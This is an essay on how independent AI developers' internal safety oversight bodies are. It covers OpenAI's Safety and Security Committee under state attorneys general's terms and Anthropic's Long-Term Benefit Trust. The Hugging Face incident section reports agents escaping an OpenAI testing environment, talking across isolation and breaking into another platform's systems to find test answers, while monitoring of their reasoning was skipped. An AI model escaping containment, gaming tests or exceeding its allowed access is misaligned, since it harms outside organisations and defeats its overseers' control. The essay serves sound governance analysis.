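# Independence rules for AI developers' internal safety oversight bodies, and when regulators can tighten them

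## What safety oversight bodies are and what makes them independent

A safety oversight body is a group inside or attached to a company that checks its managers' safety decisions. It can be a board committee, a trust with a say in who sits on the board, or an audit department. Banks, nuclear operators and aircraft makers have long had such bodies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began setting them up only in the past few years, mostly voluntarily. A body is independent to the extent that the people it oversees cannot influence it.

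Frontier developers need safety oversight bodies because the executives who decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release have a conflicting duty to bring in revenue and keep pace with competitors. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. "OpenAI Leadership" can then approve or reject the recommendations, overseen by a board committee. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026 that they look at AI development through commercial, national and human "lenses", which means the same few people weigh all three perspectives.

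Safety oversight can fail even when everyone acts in good faith. Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points to the safety policies in which developers promised to pause if their safeguards fell short. Because a pause would set a developer back badly, everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. The researchers who build a model face the same pressure. They often run the tests on it themselves, and may play down a worrying result without noticing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a harsher claim when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he alleged an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, which the state still has to prove.

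Managers sometimes choose to delay despite commercial pressure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But this gives an outsider little basis for predicting what the same managers will do when a delay would hurt the company more.

### Boards, auditors and regulators

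A company's board of directors sets strategic priorities, bears legal responsibility for overseeing risk and can replace the chief executive, but leaves managers to run the business day to day. Some directors are also executives. An independent director is not an employee and has no tie that the applicable rule treats as compromising judgment. A board committee is a group of directors assigned one subject, such as audit, risk or pay, which they can examine in more depth than the full board. The board can usually change a committee's powers unless a law or settlement fixes them.

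Outside directors work part-time and learn most of what they know about the company from the executives they oversee. Schuett describes this as a principal-agent problem in which the board (the principal) is responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives (the agents) know far more about that risk and may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

Internal audit exists to narrow that gap. An internal audit unit is part of the company but separate from the people whose work it examines. It tests whether controls work and reports to the board, typically through the audit committee. Schuett contrasts the chief risk officer, an executive who reports how large a risk is, with the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report, for instance because its method is flawed. At an AI developer, internal auditors could ask why staff never tested for a certain capability,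 or check whether teams follow the safety policy in practice or only on paper. They could also receive complaints from engineers who fear being fired for speaking up.

An external auditor comes from another organisation and examines the company against agreed criteria, as an accounting firm does when it checks financial statements against an accounting standard. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, though it does not regard itself as an auditor. A regulator is a public authority whose powers come from law. It can act without the company's invitation and, depending on the statute, can demand documents, fine the company or attach conditions to its business.

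### The three lines

Many companies divide this work using the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the standard version, last updated in September 2024. People in first-line roles make and sell the product and manage the risks that come with it. Those in second-line roles provide risk expertise and monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit is the third line and gives the board its own view of how well the other two manage risk. At an AI developer, the teams that train and ship a model would form the first line, a safety team that challenges their conclusions the second, and auditors who examine both the third. Because the lines describe roles rather than departments, one team can have both first-line and second-line duties.

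For AI developers, the most useful part of the model is the IIA's view that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whoever they report to, because their advice feeds into management's decisions. OpenAI's internal advisory group, which consists of company leaders, seems to belong to the second line. Its advice may be excellent, but a board that wanted an independent check would need another source. Internal audit protects its independence by staying out of management's decisions and by not giving assurance on any activity that it runs or recently ran. The IIA represents internal auditors, so it has a stake in ranking their assurance above that of the other two lines. Schuett, who also favours internal audit, considers outside auditors and supervisory authorities more independent still.

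Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve AI developers' safety policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and found that few included much of this. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on board committees responsible for AI risk. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision of each competitor would have scored 75%, the widest such gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may not have adopted practices that already exist, since banking, aviation and nuclear power offer mature ones to copy, whereas methods for measuring AI risk may still need to be invented. The scores cover only published commitments, so companies may do more or less than their scores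 suggest, and some policies have changed since.

### Seven questions about independence

A company can call almost any group independent. Seven questions make the claim testable.

1. Who appoints the members? A chief executive who picks the overseers can pick agreeable ones. For the head of internal audit, the IIA gives the choice to the board. With a board committee the question moves up a level, to whoever elects the directors, and at a company under a founder's control the answer may lead straight back to management.

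2. Who can remove them? Overseers who can lose their seats for an unwelcome finding have a reason to avoid making one. Legal protection may not be enough either. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023 and used it, but some of them then had to resign after criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, as Schuett recounts.

3. Which outside ties disqualify someone? Candidates for the list include a recent job at the company, a large shareholding, a supply contract and a close relative in management. Stock exchange rules already define independence for the audit committees of listed companies. A rule for AI developers would also have to deal with a small field in which many experts have worked for, advised or invested in one of the developers.

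4. Who pays? This covers both the members' own pay and the body's budget. Under the IIA's model the board approves the audit plan and funds it, so that managers cannot starve an awkward inquiry. An outside evaluator who hopes for another contract from the same developer faces a milder form of the problem.

5. What information does the body get by right? The IIA asks for unfettered access to people and data, and for private meetings between the head of audit and the board. Access that management grants case by case is weaker. Altman promised outside safety researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that OpenAI announced in November 2026 appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's own description, which ITPro quotes, offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers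 use", depending on what each evaluation needs. That can still be a lot of access. Much depends on who decides what an evaluation needs. It also matters whether evaluators may publish what they find, and Stelling and colleagues found no company among the twelve that had committed itself to leaving outside findings alone.

6. What staff does it have? Part-time members without staff must work from summaries that management wrote. Good staff are hard to find, because few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett proposes that developers train professional auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing.

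7. Can it stop a decision, or only advise? OpenAI's advisory group recommends, and the company's leaders can decide without it, as Stelling and colleagues note. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. "May" leaves open whether a given decision reaches either of them.

Good answers to some of these questions do not make up for bad answers to others. A committee of outsiders whom no executive can dismiss still depends on the executives if it sees only the information they send. The power to stop a release is also hard to combine with auditing. Auditors stay independent by keeping out of decisions, but a body that approves every release shares responsibility for the approvals, so someone else has to check whether it approves them well. This suggests that a developer needs at least two bodies, one that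 can halt releases and one that audits.

### General, scaled and triggered requirements

A rule about independence also has to settle which companies it binds, and when. The examples that follow are invented.

A general requirement applies to every company in a class, whatever its size or record. For example, a country might require every seller of AI models to name one director to receive all safety incident reports. The regulator can apply this rule without measuring anything about a company or accusing it of wrongdoing. But the duty must be light enough for a firm of ten people to meet, so it is a weak safeguard at a firm of ten thousand.

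A scaled requirement starts automatically when a company crosses a scaling threshold, a set level of a measure such as revenue or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model). Suppose the same country requires any developer with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue to have a safety committee made up entirely of independent directors. A developer that grows past that figure takes on the duty without having done anything wrong. The difficulty is choosing a measure that tracks danger and that companies cannot easily manipulate. Schuett cites one real threshold, 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, from a 2023 US executive order that a later administration revoked.

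A triggered requirement binds only one company and follows an escalation trigger, which is an event or finding that lets an outside authority impose stricter terms. Suppose an inquiry finds that managers at a developer, Halden Systems, cancelled a cyberattack test to meet a launch date and told the board that the model had passed. The authority could then order Halden to give its safety committee its own staff and to admit an outside compliance monitor for three years. Such terms often take the form of a consent order, a binding settlement that the company accepts to end a case. The terms can be tailored to the company's fault, but the authority needs evidence and a fair procedure to impose them, and a trigger that requires an accident comes too late to prevent that accident.

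One company can be under all three kinds of requirement at once. If Halden earned $2 billion a year, it would have the named director, the independent committee and the monitor.

### Freedom to object and knowledge of the technology

Most of the seven questions favour outsiders, people whose careers and savings do not depend on the developer. Outsiders are freer to object, but they know less about the technology. They may not notice that staff never ran a test, or they may delay a release over a minor flaw. Some delays are worthwhile, though. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 after six months of safety work. Schuett thinks an internal audit function might well have delayed it by further weeks or months, which he considers a benefit to society. Overseers still need enough expertise to judge which delays are useful.

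Insiders have the expertise, but they also have colleagues, bosses and often shares in the company. Senior managers can informally influence even an internal audit unit with a direct line to the board. Schuett describes resisting this influence as a continual struggle for every such unit, so he wants outside auditors as a complement. The IIA puts more weight on contact with managers. It says that "independence does not imply isolation" and that auditors learn how an organisation works by dealing with its managers regularly.

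OpenAI is trying to get both independence and close knowledge of its models through a pilot programme that places outsiders close to the work. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training through rewards. Goodfire, another of the four evaluators, will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Goodfire's staff should come to know the models well, but they will also have helped to build them. Under the IIA's rule for internal auditors, people who recently worked on an activity should leave it to another qualified party to vouch for the result.

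## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the attorneys general

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 and gave a seat to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman therefore helped judge whether models were safe to launch, although he had the strongest reason to launch them. He left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The board set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

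The board made these changes on its own and could have reversed them the same way. It lost some of that freedom in October 2025, when OpenAI needed two state attorneys general to accept a change in its legal form.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, benefits all of humanity. From 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to hand the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit with charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would then have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). Not For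 Private Gain, a campaign that includes people from two advocacy groups, had objected to the plan.

State attorneys general enforce charity law, which gave those of Delaware and California a say in OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In 2025, after talks with Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI dropped the idea of ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The two offices then negotiated further terms and agreed in October 2025 not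 to object to the recapitalization.

### What the two states required

OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the company, OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints the company's directors. The SSC remains a committee of the Foundation's board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or MOU, contains California's conditions.

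Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against the shareholders' financial interests. But on safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors and the members of the SSC must consider only the mission. This rule is hard to enforce because a director who wants an early launch can sincerely argue that it serves humanity. OpenAI has also not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", and the rule does not explicitly cover matters such as lobbying, where commercial interests could conflict with the mission.

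The SSC oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. Under the MOU, the Foundation and the company had to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI must send the attorney general this contract and any material amendments, but the public has not seen the contract.

The committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework relies on such thresholds, so without this clause managers could answer the committee's objection by showing that the model met them. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

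The chair of the SSC sits on the Foundation's board and may not sit on the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. At least one more Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025. The MOU does not require that director to join the SSC.

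Independent directors must make up a majority of the company's board. But the only tie that the MOU lists as disqualifying is a job at the company, and the company's board decides whether any other relationship or interest could compromise a director's judgment. Only independent directors may sit on three of the company's committees: audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. The MOU has no such rule for the SSC. SSC members other than the chair may sit on both boards, and the MOU itself would not stop the Foundation from giving an executive a seat on the committee again.

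Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must also be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior company managers must be available every quarter. The Foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or a weakening of its own rights over the company. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

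Delaware's terms are nearly the same as California's. The Delaware Department of Justice's list of conditions for Jennings's Statement of No Objection includes the mission-only rule, the SSC's place under the Foundation, its power to halt releases, the restriction on its chair, and the second director. Not For Private Gain (2026), a later review by the same campaign, compares the two states' documents clause by clause and also finds Delaware counterparts for the approval right, the independent majority, and the annual report. The differences are mostly local. For example, only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state. Because the terms are duplicated, the commitments to one state would survive if the other state's attorney general lost interest or was voted out.

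The MOU sets no penalty for a breach and has no clause letting the attorney general add requirements after an accident. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

### The committee's record

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers is testimony from its chair, Kolter. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He added that other models had been delayed because the committee asked for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

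A committee that delays releases has some real influence. Still, the testimony came from the SSC's own head, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Managers may not have resisted because they respect the SSC, or because it had asked only for delays that mattered little to the company.

Not For Private Gain assessed each of the commitments in September 2026. Its verdicts most relevant to the SSC and to independence follow.

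| Commitment | Verdict | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony |
| SSC has a contractual approval right | Presumed compliant | Contract unpublished |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety | Potentially noncompliant | Hugging Face and other incidents |
| Company gives the Foundation the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff |
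| Majority of the company's board is independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| Three company committees consist only of independent directors | Uncertain | Membership unpublished |
| Second Foundation-only director | To be determined | None named by September |
| Annual report on the mission | To be determined | None published by September |

These judgments come from critics. The campaign calls the restructuring a major loss for the public, and Tyler Whitmer, one of the review's signers, is also a lawyer in a separate suit against OpenAI. But where the reviewers found no information, they mostly presumed that OpenAI had complied. Their having to presume so much is a weakness of the arrangement, because outsiders cannot check an approval right without access to the contract that grants it.

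The second director and the first annual report were due in late October 2026, some weeks after the review appeared, so its verdicts cannot show whether OpenAI met those deadlines. They do show that, ten months into the twelve-month period, OpenAI had filled two new board seats with people who joined both boards in July. Either appointment could have met the requirement if the new director had joined only the Foundation's board.

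The written standards behind the SSC's decisions were also out of date. By September, OpenAI had not updated the Preparedness Framework since April 2025, although it had committed to reviewing it at least once a year. The framework therefore covered neither the two-board structure nor the SSC's right to demand safeguards. OpenAI had also planned to revise it before any model reached the "critical" capability level, but had not done so when it classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity. In August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and revise the framework. In the meantime, the SSC had no published standard for what made a critical model safe enough, so it depended more on its own judgment and on what staff told it.

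### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

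OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to step in. In May a team noticed messages between agents that should have been working in isolation, but did not understand what this meant. On 27 June responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later. It also did not run its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests. OpenAI realised its own models were behind the attack only about a week afterwards, once Hugging Face had disclosed it.

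Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about these warnings, or whether the committee took part in the decisions to continue. OpenAI has said that the SSC will oversee its investigation of the incident. This is a natural task for the committee, but a full investigation would have to cover why the SSC did not prevent the attack, so the committee would be overseeing an inquiry into its own work.

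The incident also exposed a limit in the MOU's wording. The most concrete power it names is to halt a release, and both delays in Kolter's testimony concerned models due for release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still testing. The SSC's remit does include development, and its approval right may well extend to dangerous tests. Without seeing the contract, outsiders cannot tell whether managers needed the committee's consent to resume testing on 7 July.

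### From charity review to lawsuit

Bonta first dealt with OpenAI as the supervisor of a charity, and the MOU gave his office regular meetings and advance notice of major deals. Neither side has published anything about the meetings. A coalition asked him to go further and evaluate, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, whether the Foundation's structure and its adherence to the MOU guard well enough against conflicts of interest. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy organisation, published the request.

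After the Hugging Face incident, officials turned to laws protecting consumers and the public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company. By early September, Bonta had opened his own investigation. He said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report. He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights.

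Bonta then subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September, the day after it and other developers signed the voluntary White House Accord. He asked about the attack on Hugging Face and other cybersecurity incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company looked forward to providing information.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta writes that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, the office could not get a complete list of safety failures even with a signed agreement, quarterly access to senior managers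 and a subpoena. OpenAI disputes this account and says it has engaged constructively with the office.

In the suit, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that many people share. He says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. The larger number comes from the company's own reports, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) warns against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has yet ruled on any of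 the claims.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. An audit function or a well-informed board committee exists largely to catch that sort of failure. In the lawsuit, he names both the Foundation and the company it oversees as defendants and refers to them together as "OpenAI", so he accuses both of the same conduct.

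Bonta mainly wants the court to change how OpenAI operates. He asks for orders to end the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance, the return of money and profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) predicts that such orders would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also describes the suit as an attempt to change the company's business practices. None of these press accounts mentions a request to change the SSC's membership, staff or powers, or the make-up of either board. A settlement could still include such terms, since the parties may agree to more than the state first asked for.

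The penalties alone would probably not change much. They would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants. A court could reach a far larger sum by counting each person OpenAI misled, but the orders and the claim on profits look like a more serious threat.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had, among other steps, published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from instructions. He has a point about other developers, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into outside organisations' systems, although Not For Private Gain considers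 OpenAI's incident the most serious. His reply does not explain the gap between 27 incidents and 80.

Four days before Bonta filed, Public Citizen and other advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* was brought under the same consumer statute and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from systems they do not understand. Whitmer is among the plaintiffs' lawyers.

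### Which powers depend on the nonprofit

If OpenAI had been an ordinary company from the start, Bonta could still have investigated the attack and sued over unfair business practices and a public nuisance, because those laws also apply to companies without a nonprofit parent. The advocacy groups are using one of those laws against two such companies, Google and Meta.

Bonta could not have obtained the MOU as he did if OpenAI had not wanted to rearrange a charity's assets. He and Jennings had leverage because they could have gone to court to oppose the change. Their negotiation with OpenAI produced the SSC's protected place outside the company, its chair's separation from the company's board, the 21-day notices and the meetings. Under the December 2024 plan, the two offices would have lost nearly all oversight of the business, and only shareholders could have acted if the business grossly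 disregarded the mission.

The nonprofit also gives the attorneys general a basis for challenging the overseers' own decisions, because the Foundation's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public. As Not For Private Gain argues, an attorney general could in principle intervene if the SSC released a dangerous model for commercial reasons, or if the Foundation kept company directors who undermined the mission. Most companies' directors face no public official with that power. It would be hard to use, because the state would need to know what the committee had seen and why it decided as it did. Bonta did not include this power among the stated grounds for his November lawsuit, whose title page cites only the unfair-competition and nuisance statutes.

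Both states gained these powers when OpenAI restructured, and OpenAI chose the timing. The restructuring let them ask for a more independent structure even though no accident had happened. The Hugging Face attack gave them far stronger evidence that oversight was weak, but no similar chance to ask for more. Bonta can enforce OpenAI's 2025 promises, negotiate, or persuade a judge.

OpenAI's planned share sale, reportedly due in 2027 or sooner, might give regulators another chance to tighten the rules. If the sale would weaken the Foundation's special voting shares, the Foundation would have to notify the attorneys general 21 days before consenting. The sale would also bring OpenAI under stock exchange rules on independent directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm beforehand that the Foundation will keep its power to appoint directors and that the SSC's contractual rights will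 survive. A state that wanted similar protections at developers without a charitable parent would need a statute, or some other approval that the developer needs.

### The seven questions

No one outside OpenAI has the right to choose any member of the SSC. The MOU does not specify who appoints them, but the SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, so that board would normally do so. In September 2026, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, so nearly the same people make and receive those appointments.

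Shareholders cannot remove Kolter because he has no seat on the company's board. They can dismiss company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and could use that vote against SSC members who sit on both the company's and the Foundation's boards. The MOU does not stop the Foundation's board from replacing Kolter as chair, as long as his successor also stays off the company's board.

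The rule on outside ties is loose. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined in July 2026, both run companies that are OpenAI customers and are profiled on its website. A customer's chief executive may want continued access to the best models on good terms, and might hesitate to hold back a release. But neither director is an OpenAI employee, and the company's board may find that these relationships don't compromise their judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, so on a narrow reading the board easily has its independent majority. Not For Private Gain counts a majority of directors as having business ties that could matter when mission and profit conflict.

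Money creates a less obvious conflict. The MOU doesn't specify what SSC members earn and gives the committee no budget of its own. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company, which critics valued at close to $200 billion in September 2026. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the SSC to favour speed. The rules require SSC members to ignore such interests, but the Foundation, the charity they serve, would still be richer if the company grew faster.

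Kolter, the chair, has strong rights to information that reaches the company's board. The responders who decided in June that stopping the evaluation was unnecessary worked well below that level. If nobody reported their conclusion to the board, Kolter's right to attend meetings would not have revealed it. The Foundation is also entitled to free access to the company's research, models and employees, and its own board makes the final decision in any dispute about what it reasonably needs. A determined SSC could use that clause to investigate for itself.

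The committee would need staff to carry out oversight, since its members are part-time directors. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, for grants and general operations, and by September still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so his remarks may be weak evidence about the SSC. The clause on resources would let the Foundation demand oversight staff immediately, and it is hard to see why it had not done so before the summer of 2026.

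The SSC's strongest power is to stop a decision. It can block a release that managers want and that OpenAI's own thresholds allow, and Kolter says it has formally sought a delay twice. Its power over training and internal tests depends on a contract that only OpenAI and the attorneys general can read.

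## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the practice of other developers

OpenAI's SSC reviews models and can halt their release. The five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead elect part of the company's board and leave safety decisions to the board and management. Anthropic designed the trust itself, with help from law professors and outside lawyers, whereas two attorneys general negotiated OpenAI's terms.

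Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that this status lets directors consider the public's interests but gives them little reason to, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that has no money at stake and exists to serve the company's mission.

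### How the trust elects directors

In 2023 Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust holds and which lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. The number of directors they could elect was to grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years.

The trust reached a board majority early, at least formally. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, said in an online discussion that the trust "kinda" elects a majority.

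Anthropic's filing for its share sale supports his caution. The board has seven seats, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press story. The trust alone fills three, and the other shareholders fill three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, who may have the deciding vote, but it needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders are expected to control that committee, according to the story.

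Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on a nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect a board majority, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption to give a committee seat to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister. She can therefore help veto the director on whom the trust's majority depends.

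Anthropic priced its initial public offering on 18 November 2026 at $83 a share, with trading due to start on Nasdaq the next day. The company now has five classes of stock, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes their roles.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners | None on general matters, unless the law requires it |
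| T | The trust | Class T directors only |
| F | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. They keep this voting power until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Until then, public investors cannot outvote them on general matters.

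### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to later announcements, they do this ["in consultation with Anthropic"].

Anthropic's announcement of Richard Fontaine's appointment describes the process this way, without explaining how much weight the company's opinion carries.

Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. His background is in global health. Fontaine is a national security expert. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined as the terms of two founding trustees ended, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris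 Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs followed in October.

Anthropic says its trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Trustees without equity could still be paid a fee. Each founder, by contrast, has between 241 and 245 million shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which makes each stake worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but they still have a far larger financial interest in the share price than the trustees do.

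### Notice and amendment

Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Notice gives the trustees time to object or replace directors, but not a veto.

Anthropic expected most changes to the arrangement to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Anthropic said it included the failsafe because the trust is an experiment and the company might need to correct a mistake in its design.

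The share sale changed who can override the trustees, and the founders and employees can now do so together, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees' voting power on such matters depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest backers, receive Class N stock, which has no general vote. The trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

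### Is the trust a real check?

The best argument for the trust is that people with no shares choose directors who oversee a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The trustees are also separate from the directors they elect, whereas at OpenAI the Foundation's board and the company's board have nearly the same members. A director who ignored a safety problem could lose the seat, so the trust may influence decisions without ever removing anyone.

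But removing directors is a slow and indirect way to stop a dangerous release. If the trustees believed that managers were about to launch an unsafe model, they could not block the launch or dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. They could replace the three directors whom they alone elect, but those three would still need a fourth vote. If the seventh director sided with management, the trustees could not remove that person without the nominating committee's consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by La Nación, similarly says that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the directors.

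Defenders can reply that the founders cannot fill the seventh seat alone either, because the trust nominates the director. A director acceptable to both sides might be more open to persuasion than one who owed the seat to either. That would help in a close case, but not if the trust had to act against the founders' united opposition.

The override is a more serious weakness. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the share sale, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The filing has since made the voting structure much clearer, but the objection still stands. If founders and employees can overrule the trustees, the check is weakest when both groups agree that the trustees are wrong.

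Trustees can also fail, which is a reason to have some kind of override. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the ice-cream maker's independent guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. They think this risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a "kill switch" over the trust. But a court or regulator could hold the switch instead of the people the trustees oversee, or the rules could require a finding of misconduct before it is used.

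After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A structure that prevents a sudden dismissal gives the business stability, but it also makes it harder for overseers to act when they have good grounds for one.

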